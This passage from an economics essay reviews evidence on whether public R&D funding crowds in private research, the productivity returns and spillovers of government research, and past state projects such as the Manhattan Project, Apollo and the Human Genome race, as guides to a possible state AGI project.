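#### American states

Pallante, Russo and Roventini (2023), in *Does public R&D funding crowd-in private R&D investment?*, applied a similar method to American states. When national spending on military research rises, states that already do a lot of it get more of the new money, so the study compared states that do different amounts. It found elasticities of 0.11 to 0.14, which are positive, like the estimate for French companies, but well below the estimate for industries in different countries.

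Because states share one federal government, comparing them avoids confusing the effects of the defence budget with those of national policies that change at the same time. However, engineers and companies can move between states. If a defence build-up draws an aerospace team from Ohio to California, California's private research rises and Ohio's falls, so comparing the two will show a gain that the country did not receive. The comparison also leaves out any rise in engineers' pay that affects every state equally.

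### Converting an elasticity into dollars

An elasticity of 0.5 sounds like 50 cents on the dollar, but it is a ratio of percentages. To convert it, let S be public research spending and R private research spending. An extra 1% of public money costs S/100. It raises private research by the elasticity, ε, in percent, which is worth ε × R/100. Dividing the second amount by the first gives:

Private dollars per extra public dollar = ε × R/S

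If private research is three times public research, an elasticity of 0.5 means that an extra public dollar brings $1.50 of private money. If the two are equal, it brings 50 cents. The same formula shows why a low elasticity in France still gave a large effect in euros:

| Case | Elasticity | Private research ÷ public research | Private money per extra public dollar or euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private research three times as large | 0.5 | 3 | $1.50 |
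| Private and public research equal | 0.5 | 1 | $0.50 |
| US aerospace products, 2002 | 0.518 | 1.24 | $0.64 |
| French companies, average | 0.119 | About 7 | €0.85 |
| All research inside US companies, 2024 | 0.5 | About 19 | $9.50 |

The last row is not believable. Federal money pays for only 5% of the research in American companies, and it is hard to see how one more dollar of it could lead them to spend $9.50. In Japan, where the public share in the OECD data was under 2%, the formula would give more than $24. The elasticity must therefore be lower where public money is a small part of the total, which a single average does not show.

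The effects of large funding changes are also hard to estimate. Moretti and colleagues estimate that $3.0 billion of defence research brought $1.9 billion of private research into American aerospace in 2002. They remove 70% of the industry's public funding and assume that private research falls by the same amount for each dollar cut. If the elasticity were constant instead, the fall would be about $2.5 billion. Neither figure has much support, because the data contain few changes of that size.

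Both problems apply to AI, where private spending is already very large and a state project would be a sudden addition. Multiplying a planned budget by 0.5 or by $1.50 would give a number that looks precise but has almost no evidence to support it.

### How much of the money goes into pay

All the estimates so far measure dollars spent, and a dollar buys less research if scientists' pay rises. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argues that this happens on a large scale. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly, so when the government spends more, part of the money raises the pay of people who were already doing research.

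Goolsbee tested this with American survey data on pay. Federal research spending raised scientists' and engineers' wages significantly, most of all in occupations close to defence, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the findings, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers saw no such increase. This contrast strengthens the case that federal spending caused the raises, because a general boom in engineering would probably have raised pay in those fields too.

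Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a 10% rise in spending increases actual research by only about 6.7% to 7.7%.

A simple calculation shows where such a gap comes from. Let η be the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. If total spending on salaries rises by 10%, pay rises by roughly 10/(1 + η) percent, and the rest of the increase buys more people. Suppose salaries are 60% of the budget and the other 40% goes on equipment, whose price doesn't change:

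| How easily the number of researchers grows | Rise in pay | Rise in staff | Rise in actual research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (η = 0) | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Moderately (η = 1) | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Easily (η = 4) | 2% | 8% | 8.8% |

The middle case falls within Goolsbee's range. The 4% figure in the first row is a high estimate, because extra equipment is of limited use without people to run it. If equipment were scarce and became more expensive too, the increase in research could be close to zero.

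Higher pay also affects companies that receive no public money. Suppose 1,000 people can do a certain kind of research, of whom 800 work for companies at $200,000 a year and 200 for the government. The government hires 100 more, and pay rises to $215,000. The higher pay brings 60 new people into the field, so the companies lose 40. Their salary bill still goes up, from $160 million to $163.4 million. A study of spending would report that public money had crowded in private research by 2%, even though the companies had lost 5% of their researchers.

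National totals, such as those Levy and Terleckyj used, are the most prone to this mistake. Comparing companies in the same year avoids part of it, because pay rises at all of them. But such comparisons don't count the harm to companies without contracts, and that harm may even make the contractors look better.

#### Later evidence on staff and pay

Moretti and colleagues checked whether the extra research spending they found went to more staff or to higher pay. In France, the number of research staff grew about as fast as research spending, and pay rose much less. Across all the wealthy countries they studied, public money was associated with both more staff and higher pay, but the effect on staff was larger. Pallante and colleagues also found that employment rose in research-intensive industries, especially for engineers.

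These results suggest that Goolsbee's figure is too pessimistic for many programmes, but they have two limitations. First, the estimates of staff and pay that use the defence instrument are mostly too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, so the clearer pattern comes from simple correlations. Second, an industry can hire from other industries, just as a state can hire from other states. French aerospace firms may find engineers easily because they hire them away from French carmakers. Goolsbee looked at the pay of whole occupations across the country, which is the better test of whether total research can grow.

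The studies therefore agree more than they seem to. Public money raises private research spending in many industries, and much of the increase is real for the industry that receives it. The gain to the whole economy is smaller and depends mainly on how quickly more people can enter the field.

### When displacement is worst

Public spending is likely to displace the most private research when people and equipment are scarce and their supply can't grow quickly. A small programme in a large field has little effect on pay, and a slow expansion gives students time to train and suppliers time to build. A large programme started in a hurry in a specialised field has to take most of its staff and machines from other organisations.

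In a model by David and Hall, cited by David and colleagues, displacement is also more likely where the government already employs or pays for a large share of the field's researchers. It is more likely, too, where public money goes to contracts instead of grants, because university grants tend to produce general knowledge and train new scientists. An early study by Hamberg gives some support to the first condition. Defence contracts were associated with more private research in most of the eight industries examined, but the link was not significant in aircraft and missiles, where defence paid for nearly 90% of all research.

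Public research that at first displaces private research can later increase it. In the American drug industry, Toole found that publicly funded basic research, done mainly outside companies, raised private research after six to eight years, with an elasticity of about 0.5. In that time, new knowledge creates projects worth funding, and the students who worked on the grants become available to companies. A government racing to build AGI would bear the early displacement and might not see the later benefit until the race was over.

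A state AGI project that expanded rapidly would come close to the worst case, because experienced AI researchers and advanced chips are both scarce. If the state hired a private lab instead, the main danger would be that public money replaced private money. A lab that already intends to build AGI, and can raise the capital, may use a government contract to pay for work it had planned anyway. The contract would speed up the work only if it provided something the lab could not get for itself.

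Displacement would not necessarily make the state slower than its rivals, however. In the example with 1,000 researchers, the government hires 100 more, but the economy ends up with only 60 more. The government still gains on the companies, because its team grows by half while they lose 5% of theirs.

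## Counting the benefits that reach the rest of the economy

Most public research is meant to benefit someone other than the organisation that performs it, such as patients, other scientists or an industry that doesn't exist yet. The organisation's own return therefore leaves out most of the benefits the government was paying for.

Dyèvre (2024), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, cites a study of NIH funding by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues. For each extra $10 million, there were 1.4 extra company patents in the medical area that received the money and 2.2 in other areas. These figures come from separate estimates and don't add up to the study's overall 2.7, but they suggest that an evaluation limited to the funded area would miss more than half of the new patents.

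Much of the value of research also goes to others when companies do the work. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) cites a study by Myers and Lanahan of small companies with research grants from the Energy Department. The companies captured only 25% to 50% of the value of their research, as measured by patents.

Studies like these cover one programme at a time and miss any benefit that never leads to a patent. The alternative is to look for the effect of all public research on the productivity of all American business. This catches gains anywhere in the country, but the sample is small, at about 70 years and one country, as Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*.

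### Finding funding changes that the economy did not cause

Simply comparing research spending with productivity over those 70 years would be misleading. Congress sometimes raises research budgets to fight a recession, and recessions affect productivity in other ways. A promising technology may also attract public money even if it would have raised productivity without it.

Fieldhouse and Mertens's study of American research funding (December 2025 version) is the most thorough attempt to get around this. It uses appropriations, the sums Congress votes, because agencies may spend the money years later, when companies have already reacted to the news. They collected the research appropriations of five agencies for fiscal years 1947 to 2019: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation. These agencies usually account for about 90% of federal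 research spending.

They then picked out 257 large changes, meaning a rise of at least 5% or a cut of at least 2.5% after inflation. For each one, they read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why it had happened. They excluded 46 made in response to the state of the economy, such as the NIH's share of the 2009 stimulus. They kept those made for other reasons, such as the response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, President Nixon's "war on cancer" and President Reagan's military build-up.

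The last step is to see what happened to productivity after each change. For every horizon h, from the same quarter to almost 15 years later, they ran a separate regression:

Productivity(t + h) = c(h) + γ(h) × z(t) + controls + error

Here z(t) is the change in appropriations in quarter t, relative to the government's existing research stock, and c(h) is a constant. The coefficient γ(h) measures how much productivity had changed h quarters later. Plotting the γ values in order of h gives the path of the effect over time and requires no assumption about how long research takes to affect productivity.

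The controls account for slower influences that the historical record can't rule out. They include past productivity, past public and private research, and share prices in the high-tech, manufacturing and health industries. Investors tend to notice a promising technology early, so if Congress was only following the same news, share prices should reflect much of it.

### What happened to productivity

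Business productivity didn't change noticeably for several years after a rise in nondefence appropriations, then climbed slowly. The gain became statistically significant between 8 and 15 years after the vote. When the new money raised the government's research stock by a peak of 1%, productivity ended up about 0.2% higher.

Only part of this came directly from research, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads, and power and water systems. For each extra dollar of nondefence research stock, the stock of nondefence public structures rose by up to $1.46. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract the likely effect of this construction on productivity, which leaves a direct elasticity of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.15).

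They think economic growth created a need for the new infrastructure, and that universities used the overhead payments in their grants to put up buildings. Both explanations are plausible. But the building boom could also mean that research budgets rose when governments were expanding anyway, in which case the controls may not have removed every outside influence.

The result holds up well in other respects. Adding back the 46 changes that responded to the economy hardly alters it. Without NASA's appropriations, the elasticity is still 0.11, but the confidence interval widens to 0.08–0.20. Leaving out the late 1950s and early 1960s makes the result only marginally significant. Much of the estimate's precision therefore comes from the space race, when research budgets changed the most.

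### Working out the return

For nondefence research, Fieldhouse and Mertens give an elasticity of about 0.06, and the stock averaged 3.9% of GDP over the postwar period. Dividing the first by the second gives the yearly return:

Return = 0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.54, or 154% a year

Each additional dollar of nondefence research stock is therefore associated with about $1.54 more output every year. The stock loses about 16% of its value a year, so the return after depreciation is about 138%.

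The 154% return is approximate, partly because the elasticity of 0.06 is rounded. That elasticity is the 0.11 for all government research multiplied by the nondefence share of the stock, which is roughly one half. Using exactly one half gives an elasticity of 0.055 and a return of 141%. The share calculated from the average stocks, 3.9% of GDP for nondefence and 2.7% for defence, is 59%, which gives a return of 167%. Fieldhouse and Mertens measure the stock and GDP in constant prices and get 185%.

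They also estimate the return without estimating an elasticity first, and get 171%, with a 95% confidence interval of 107% to 222%. Their reliable estimates range from 140% to 210%. These calculations assume that the rest of the economy gains as much as business does, and that one average describes the whole period since the war. The elasticity also depends on the depreciation rate. It is 0.18 if research never loses value and 0.09 if research loses value twice as fast as the official statistics assume.

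A return this high is easier to believe than Lichtenberg and Siegel's 134% for basic research inside companies, because these gains are spread across the economy instead of going to a single organisation.

Fieldhouse and Mertens also calculate how much nondefence research contributed to productivity growth, using their middle assumption about infrastructure:

| Period | Productivity growth per year | Points from nondefence research | Share |
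|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1969 | 1.98% | 0.48 | 24% |
| 1970–1989 | 0.98% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15% | 0.19 | 17% |
| 2010–2021 | 0.87% | 0.19 | 22% |

Government research thus accounts for about a fifth of postwar productivity growth, and the slower growth of that research after the 1960s accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the productivity slowdown that followed. The table applies the same elasticity to every period, so it doesn't test that value. It also assumes that defence research contributed nothing.

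### What defence money did

The assumption about defence is made for convenience, because the defence estimates are too imprecise to use. The estimated elasticity for defence research ranges from −0.13 to 0.20 depending on the model, and no estimate differs reliably from zero. One confidence interval runs from −1.20 to 0.04. Fieldhouse and Mertens conclude that they cannot tell whether the effect is positive or negative.

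There are good reasons to expect smaller spillovers from defence research. Secrecy keeps other companies from learning about the results. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, much of it for weapons with no civilian use, while up to 32 cents of each extra nondefence dollar went to basic research. But the benefits may take more than 15 years to appear, in which case this method would miss them.

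An extra dollar of federal nondefence research stock was associated with at most 20 cents more private research stock. For defence research, the increase reached 85 cents after about five years, which fits the earlier evidence that defence contracts raise private research. Later in the 15-year period, however, private research stock fell by as much as 88 cents for each extra defence dollar. Estimates that measure the response just one year ahead, such as the main cross-country one, would capture only the initial rise.

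In this study, an extra dollar of nondefence research spending raised research inside the agencies by at most 30 cents. The rest went to businesses, universities and contractor-run laboratories, so the high return is not evidence about the agencies' own laboratories.

### Companies that work in the same fields as public agencies

Individual companies provide a much larger sample. Dyèvre matched American listed companies to their patents from 1950 to 2020 and measured how much each one stood to learn from publicly funded research. The measure compares the technologies in which a company and an agency hold patents:

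Exposure = sum over all agencies of (the agency's share × log of the agency's patents)

A battery maker's patents overlap with the Energy Department's much more than with the Agriculture Department's, so the Energy Department gets a larger share. Each company's shares add up to one. The analysis leaves out makers of aircraft, missiles and drugs, among others, because the government is also an important customer in these industries.

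Agencies may produce more patents in a field because the field is booming, which would help companies anyway. Dyèvre therefore used the agencies' research budgets from five years earlier to predict their patents. Many of these budgets changed because of wars, the space race or the oil crisis. Dyèvre estimates that 1% more exposure raised a company's productivity by 0.025% over the next five years (standard error 0.009). Companies also spent more on their own research, but their sales and employment didn't change detectably. Smaller companies gained more.

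If the extra patents caused the productivity gains, productivity should not have risen faster at the more exposed companies before those patents appeared. The estimate for the previous five years is 0.011%, which doesn't differ reliably from zero but is almost half the size of the main result. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimate rose to 0.071% when Dyèvre used only the 47 budget changes that most clearly had political causes.

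#### Luck at the patent office

Budget changes affect only public research, so they can't show whether it spills over more than private research. To compare the two, Dyèvre used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, and that the patent office assigns applications to them more or less at random within each field. An agency or company that happens to get lenient examiners ends up with more patents, which exposes companies in similar fields to more patented knowledge.

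In the preferred version, 1% more exposure to publicly funded patents raised productivity by 0.084%, and 1% more exposure to private patents raised it by 0.042%. This is the basis for Dyèvre's claim that public research spills over two to three times as much as private research. But the standard error on the private figure is 0.230, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.41% to 0.49%. Private spillovers could be several times larger than public ones, or zero. Dyèvre acknowledges when discussing these results that the evidence is mixed, but writes more confidently in the paper's summary.

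A more basic limitation of the method is that examiners decide whether to grant a patent after the research is finished, so a lenient examiner doesn't add to the research. Dyèvre suggests that a granted patent makes an invention better known and more trusted. If so, the estimates measure the value of that added publicity and trust, which may be quite different from the value of more research.

Dyèvre's description of the patents is more convincing. Scientific papers make up 22% of the citations in publicly funded patents and 6% in private ones. Inventions in a wider range of fields build on publicly funded patents, and small companies cite them more. Publicly funded patents also rely more on science when compared with private ones from the same type of organisation, including companies. We would expect these patterns if publicly funded research had large spillovers, but they don't measure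 how large the spillovers are.

### Public money and private ownership

Patents can also be linked to the whole economy. Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, sorted American patents filed from 1950 to 2015 by who paid for the research and who owned the result. They then looked at what happened to productivity and GDP after an unexpected surge in each group, controlling for the state of the economy, research spending and patents in the other groups. To make the groups comparable, they scaled each surge to equal 1% of all patents:

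| Who paid | Who owns the patent | Share of patents | Peak effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Private organisation | 2% | About 0.2%, after 8 to 9 years |
| Private organisation | Private organisation | 97% | At most 0.1% |
| Government | Government | 1% | No significant average effect |

Publicly funded, privately owned patents make up only 2% of all patents, but they also accounted for about 20% of the medium-term fluctuations in productivity and GDP growth. However, the table shows the effects of a very unusual rise in these patents, because a surge equal to 1% of all patents would increase their number by about half.

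Gazzani and colleagues also checked their results using the appropriations that Fieldhouse and Mertens had classified, and found the same ranking. This is reassuring, but the two studies are not fully independent because both use that classification.

The weak result for government-owned patents does not show that government laboratories perform poorly. Jaffe and Lerner found that 42% of the patents from the Energy Department's laboratories belonged to someone other than the government, so many laboratory inventions would fall into the successful group. The weak result is also an average, and the most disruptive government-owned patents were associated with larger gains than any other group.

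#### Is the return per dollar twice as high?

Gazzani and colleagues estimate that the research behind a patent costs an average of $25.1 million when publicly funded and $0.82 million when privately funded. They also estimate that each public dollar raises GDP by $8.86 over eight years and each private dollar by $4.72, so the public return looks about twice as high. But the 68% intervals overlap widely, from $4.60 to $13 for public money and from $1.20 to $8.20 for private money, and the usual 95% intervals would be much wider.

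The dollar figures are also hard to reconcile with the patent results. Multiplying the cost of a patent by the gain per dollar gives a GDP gain of $222 million for each publicly funded patent and less than $4 million for each private one, a ratio of more than 50 to 1. The table, which compares surges of the same number of patents, suggests a ratio closer to 2 to 1. At that ratio, public research would produce much less per dollar than private research, since its patents cost 30 times as much. The two calculations may have scaled the surges differently, but unless that explains the difference, the claim of a doubled return deserves little weight.

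### Is public research more productive than private research?

Comparing the 140% to 210% social return on nondefence research with the 20% to 30% private return that companies typically earn on their own research leaves out the spillovers from company research. The private return is therefore the wrong benchmark, though people often use it to support this claim.

In their 2025 paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens use social returns on both sides of the comparison. For private research they use an estimate of 55% by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, who studied how companies responded to tax incentives. For all research they use 67%, which Jones and Summers calculated from American growth rates, assuming that all long-run growth in output per person comes from research.

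Private research made up 54.1% of the total on average and government research 45.9%. If the total return is simply the weighted average, then:

67% = 0.541 × 55% + 0.459 × government return

The government return is therefore 81%. The same method splits it into defence and nondefence research:

| Research | Social return per year | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 55% | Estimated from tax incentives |
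| All government | 81% | Implied by the other returns |
| Government, nondefence | 171% | Estimated from appropriations |
| Government, defence | About 10% | Implied by the other returns |

Fieldhouse and Mertens say their high estimates "broadly align" with earlier work on private and total research. They mean that all these estimates can be true at once, but they still conclude that the return on public research is well above the return on private research.

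The 81% return on government research is much less certain than it looks because it is calculated by subtracting one estimate from another. Each percentage point of error in the 67% return on all research shifts the 81% by about 2.2 points. If the true return on all research were 55%, government research would have the same return as private research. The defence figure is even less certain. It is 34% with the low estimate for nondefence research and −22% with the high estimate.

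Nondefence research probably still has an advantage, since only a large error could close the gap between 171% and 55%. But much of the advantage probably comes from what the government chooses to fund. About 34 cents of each federal nondefence research dollar goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private dollar. Companies leave many good basic projects to the government because they can't keep most of the benefits.

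The return is also higher when the stock of research is small relative to GDP. The stock of business research grew from about 1% of GDP after the war to almost 15% in recent years. At an elasticity of 0.06, which gives nondefence research its 154% return, a stock of 15% would return only 40%. Even if both kinds of researcher were equally good, the size of the stocks would produce this entire difference. For the same reason, a government that tripled its nondefence stock relative to GDP should expect the return on the next dollar to fall from 154% to about 51%.

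The evidence gives good support for spending more public money on open, nondefence research, but it doesn't show that a government would get more out of the same project than a company would.

### What the lag means when time is short

The delay before productivity rises has several parts, which Fieldhouse and Mertens trace after an increase in nondefence appropriations:

| Years after the vote | What changes |
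|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | Research spending hardly moves |
| 3 to 8 | The country has more researchers and publishes more books on technology |
| About 6 | Research spending peaks |
| 7 to 13 | Companies and others obtain more valuable patents |
| 8 to 15 | Business productivity is clearly higher |

Some of this delay comes from the budget process, not from the difficulty of research. A government in a hurry could spend faster if it could find the people and equipment, but it would have much less control over what happens after a discovery. Dyèvre cites a survey in which American manufacturers took an average of 6.4 years to bring a product to market after the research behind it was published.

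The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised large increases in semiconductor and other research. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated how full funding would affect productivity under two assumptions about timing. If research raises productivity as soon as the money is spent, the gain peaks at about 0.19% in 2028, still about six years after the law passed. If the gain follows the slower path seen after past appropriations, and indirect effects such as new infrastructure are included, it reaches 0.2% to 0.4%, but only after about eight years.

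The lag of 8 to 15 years is the time new knowledge takes to spread through the economy. A state project can reach its own technical goal sooner, as the moon programme did in eight years. The 140% to 210% return is therefore not relevant to who will finish first, because most of it arrives after the race is over and goes to people outside the project.

The defence results are more relevant to a secret AGI project than the nondefence results, because the project would lack the openness that lets other companies learn from nondefence research. It would also concentrate on building one system, so more of its money would probably go to development than to basic science. The defence estimates are too imprecise to predict the project's spillovers, and it would be a mistake to assume that they would match those of the NIH.

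A low spillover wouldn't count against such a project if the government wanted the system itself. A new submarine can be worth its cost even if it doesn't make any business more productive. The project's speed would depend on its technical progress per dollar, which none of these economy-wide studies measures.

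## Using past state projects and public-private races as evidence

The average return on public research is little help in predicting how fast a government could finish one urgent project. The obvious alternative is to look at individual past projects, as officials already do. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025.

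### What to ask of each case

Five things matter about each project: its goal, its cost in today's money, how long it took, whether a private rival was attempting the same thing, and what would probably have happened without the state. The last is a judgement, but it limits what we can conclude from the project. The Manhattan Project shows that a government can move fast, but not that it is faster than a company, because no company in 1942 was going to build an atomic bomb.

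The costs below are approximate and in 2025 dollars, converted with a price index for the whole US economy.

| Project | Goal | Cost | Time | Private rival | Likely result without the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb | $32 billion | 3.5 years | None | No bomb by 1945 |
| US wartime research office | Dozens of technologies, such as radar | $9 billion | 5 years | None for most of the work | Some of the same technologies, later |
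| Apollo | Land people on the Moon and bring them back | $144 billion | 8 years | None | No landing for decades |
| Human Genome Project | The sequence of human DNA | $6 billion | 12.5 years | Celera | A rougher, privately owned sequence |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that could reason | $0.8 billion | 10 years, main aims missed | Computer makers, indirectly | Little difference |
| Strategic Computing (US) | Machine intelligence for the military | $2.4 billion | 10 years, main aims missed | Computer makers, indirectly | Slower progress in parallel computing |

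People remember successful state projects much better than failed ones. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, found that somebody calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for everything from cancer to nutritional supplements. After the oil crises, the US government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support fuel projects that industry thought too risky. It closed in 1986, and nobody calls for a new one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the United States spent more on energy technology research between 1974 and 2008 than on either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, with results that most observers consider weaker.

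If a government starts ten crash projects and three succeed, anyone who studies only those three will conclude that crash projects work. Including the two computing projects in the table partly corrects for this bias, but six cases are still not a fair sample.

### The Manhattan Project

The project was slow to start but then moved fast. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about the military uses of uranium in 1939, and the government formed a small committee that achieved little for about two years. Encouraging British calculations then changed officials' minds. Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The first test explosion took place in July 1945, three and a half years after the tentative approval and almost six years after the letter.

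The Manhattan Project was also far over budget. The Congressional Research Service puts its cost at $2.2 billion in dollars of the time, against an original estimate of $148 million. Wellerstein points out that even the $400 million estimate that Vannevar Bush, the project's scientific chief, gave Roosevelt in December 1942 was only a fifth of the final cost. The first money came from funds the president could spend without asking Congress. Later, a few congressional leaders approved whatever the project needed without telling their colleagues what it was for. A private company that overspent this badly would probably have lost its investors. The state's advantage was that it could keep paying, which doesn't mean it got more out of each dollar.

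Most of the money did not go to research at all. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) breaks down spending of $1.89 billion to the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 21% |
| Raw materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
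| Overhead and heavy water plants | 3% |

Much of this spending was meant to save time. Nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work, so the project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, reactors for plutonium, and heavy water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for the reactors. A company with a limited budget would normally have tested the methods first and then built the best one, which would have cost less but taken longer.

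Private companies also did much of the work. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and other companies ran the enrichment plants. These terms did little to keep costs down, but the government cared much more about speed. The project is therefore weak evidence about what government employees can do on their own.

### What the wartime research contracts left behind

The atomic work began in a much broader programme, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also led. According to Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, OSRD decided at the start to contract research out to universities and companies instead of building its own laboratories. They report that its spending rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million in its third. By the end it had spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts,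 and ten states received 90% of the money.

OSRD succeeded at many projects at once, including radar, mass-produced penicillin and a fuse that set off shells near their targets. In *America, Jump-started* (2023), Gross and Sampat studied what happened to the places and technologies it funded. They matched OSRD contracts to patent records and, within each county, compared technologies that had received a lot of OSRD funding with those that had received little.

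Patenting in the heavily funded areas surged during the war, fell back to its old level when the contracts ended, and then rose sharply for decades. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) reports that doubling the share of patents that OSRD had funded was associated with 30% more patents by 1970. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that by then American patenting in these technologies had risen more than 50% above British and French levels. Britain and France came out of the war much poorer, but that should have held back all their technologies, including those that OSRD hadn't funded.

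The effect on jobs is less certain. In the earlier version, a doubling of OSRD patents was associated with 60% to 65% more jobs in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s. According to ITIF, the later version found that a doubling of the OSRD share more than doubled high-tech manufacturing employment by 1980. The measures differ somewhat, but the estimates are far enough apart that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

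OSRD funded the best laboratories it could find, and these might have outperformed others without its money. The later growth was concentrated in counties that had patented heavily in the same fields before the war. The temporary fall after 1945 is some evidence against the idea that these places would have grown anyway, since places already on the rise should have kept rising. Gross and Sampat conclude that the contracts strengthened existing clusters and did not create new ones.

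*Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) also attributes the clusters' continued growth to companies, universities and skilled people attracting one another, rather than to continued federal funding. Its evidence is that growth does not vary with the number of government-funded patents in each area after the war. This is a weak test because the Army and Navy usually let contractors own their patents, and before 1980 patent records often omitted government funding. Places such as Silicon Valley may have received far more military money than the patents show.

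The clusters came from work that eventually became public. During the war, the government could order inventors to keep their patent applications secret, and in some fields it did so for more than half of the applications. Gross found in separate research that these orders pushed companies out of the affected fields and held back later inventions, though they also kept sensitive technology hidden.

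### Apollo and the limits of its benefits

President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, and astronauts landed in July 1969. NASA's yearly budget rose eightfold between 1961 and 1966. Like OSRD, NASA relied mostly on contractors, whose staff grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,200 to 34,300.

Advocates of new "moonshots" often claim that Apollo also made the whole economy more productive. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) tests this claim with American manufacturing data from 1947 to 1992. The usual selection problem was severe because NASA was in a hurry and hired companies that were already good.

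Kantor and Whalley needed to measure which places were suited to space work without relying on NASA's choices, so they searched American patents from before 1958 for text resembling declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. The matches showed which industries in which counties already had the right knowledge before NASA existed. Their 2023 working paper, *Moonshot*, covers 19 industries in 86 urban counties. Two of the industries, electronics and transport equipment, received about 90% of NASA's manufacturing contract money.

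The method is a triple difference. It compares growth before and after the space race began, between places with and without the right knowledge, and between space industries and other industries:

Effect = (extra growth of space industries in well-suited places) − (extra growth of other industries in well-suited places)

Suppose that after 1958 electronics grew by 80% in well-suited places and 40% elsewhere, while other industries grew by 25% and 20% respectively. The gap is 40 percentage points in electronics and 5 in other industries, so the estimated effect is 35 points. Subtracting the gap in other industries removes any advantage that innovative places have across all industries. The two kinds of place had grown at about the same rate between 1947 and 1958, as the method requires.

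The space industries in well-suited places grew by an extra 35% to 50% in employment, capital and value added (a company's sales minus what it buys from others), but they did not become more productive. Kantor and Whalley detected no gains for other industries in the same counties or for neighbouring counties. If companies had needed time to learn from the new technology, the effects should have grown by the late 1980s, but they were no larger then.

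Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, according to Kantor and Whalley's *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025). Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, gives 60 to 80 cents as the usual figure for government spending. The estimate is not very stable. In the 2023 working paper, it was $1.60 and about average for government spending. The working paper also calculated a social return of 77% a year from the same estimates as the $1.60, so the 77% doesn't belong alongside the published 30 cents.

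Kantor and Whalley argue that spillovers were missing because NASA mostly combined existing technologies and developed them faster. It produced little new basic knowledge, and other manufacturers had no use for products such as the lunar lander. This fits the evidence that basic research produces larger spillovers than development does.

However, comparing counties cannot detect a benefit that reached all of them. For example, Apollo's demand for computer chips may have made electronics better and cheaper across the country. Kantor and Whalley also compared whole industries nationwide and again found no productivity gain, but they consider that a weaker test. Their data leave out NASA's own research centres, its university grants, and all benefits outside manufacturing.

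Some economy-wide research does find a large effect. The commentary *Space exploration and economic growth* describes a study that found space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised American GDP by an average of 2.2% after 20 years. Such a study can capture gains that reached everyone, but Kantor and Whalley's evidence is better on cause and effect. Their evidence makes large local spillovers unlikely, though national spillovers remain an open question.

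Apollo met its deadline, which is more relevant for judging a race. No company was trying to reach the Moon, so it is unclear whether a private effort with the same money would have taken longer. Falcon 9's low cost doesn't help answer this, because SpaceX could build on what NASA had learned.

### The race to sequence the human genome

The Human Genome Project is the only case here in which a state project and a company raced towards the same goal. It began in 1990 with a plan to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA by 2005, at a cost of about $3 billion. The US government paid for most of it, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for much of the British share. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter formed a company, later named Celera, to do the job within three years.

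Both sides used the shotgun method, breaking DNA into random fragments, reading them, and reassembling them by matching overlaps. The public project first divided the genome into long pieces whose positions it knew, then applied the method to each piece. This was slower but made it easier to put the fragments in the right place. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to reassemble the fragments.

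Celera and the public laboratories spent roughly the same amount, about $300 million each, to produce a rough draft of the human genome over the same period. The public laboratories spent almost all of theirs after Celera had appeared. People often say Celera did the job for a tenth of the public cost, but that comparison is unfair because the public project's $3 billion also covered maps of the genome, the DNA of other species, better sequencing technology and research on ethics.

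Celera also added the public laboratories' data, which they posted online within 24 hours, to its own. Celera's fragments covered the genome about five times over, and the public data raised that to about eight, so more than a third of the data behind its published draft came from the public side. Celera's scientists later published a version assembled from the company's data alone, which suggests that its method could have worked without this help, though with a less complete result. The public side also gained from private work, because many of its laboratories bought new high-speed sequencing machines from Celera's parent company.

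#### What the rival changed

The public project moved much faster after Celera appeared:

| Date | Public project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starts, aiming to finish in 2005 | |
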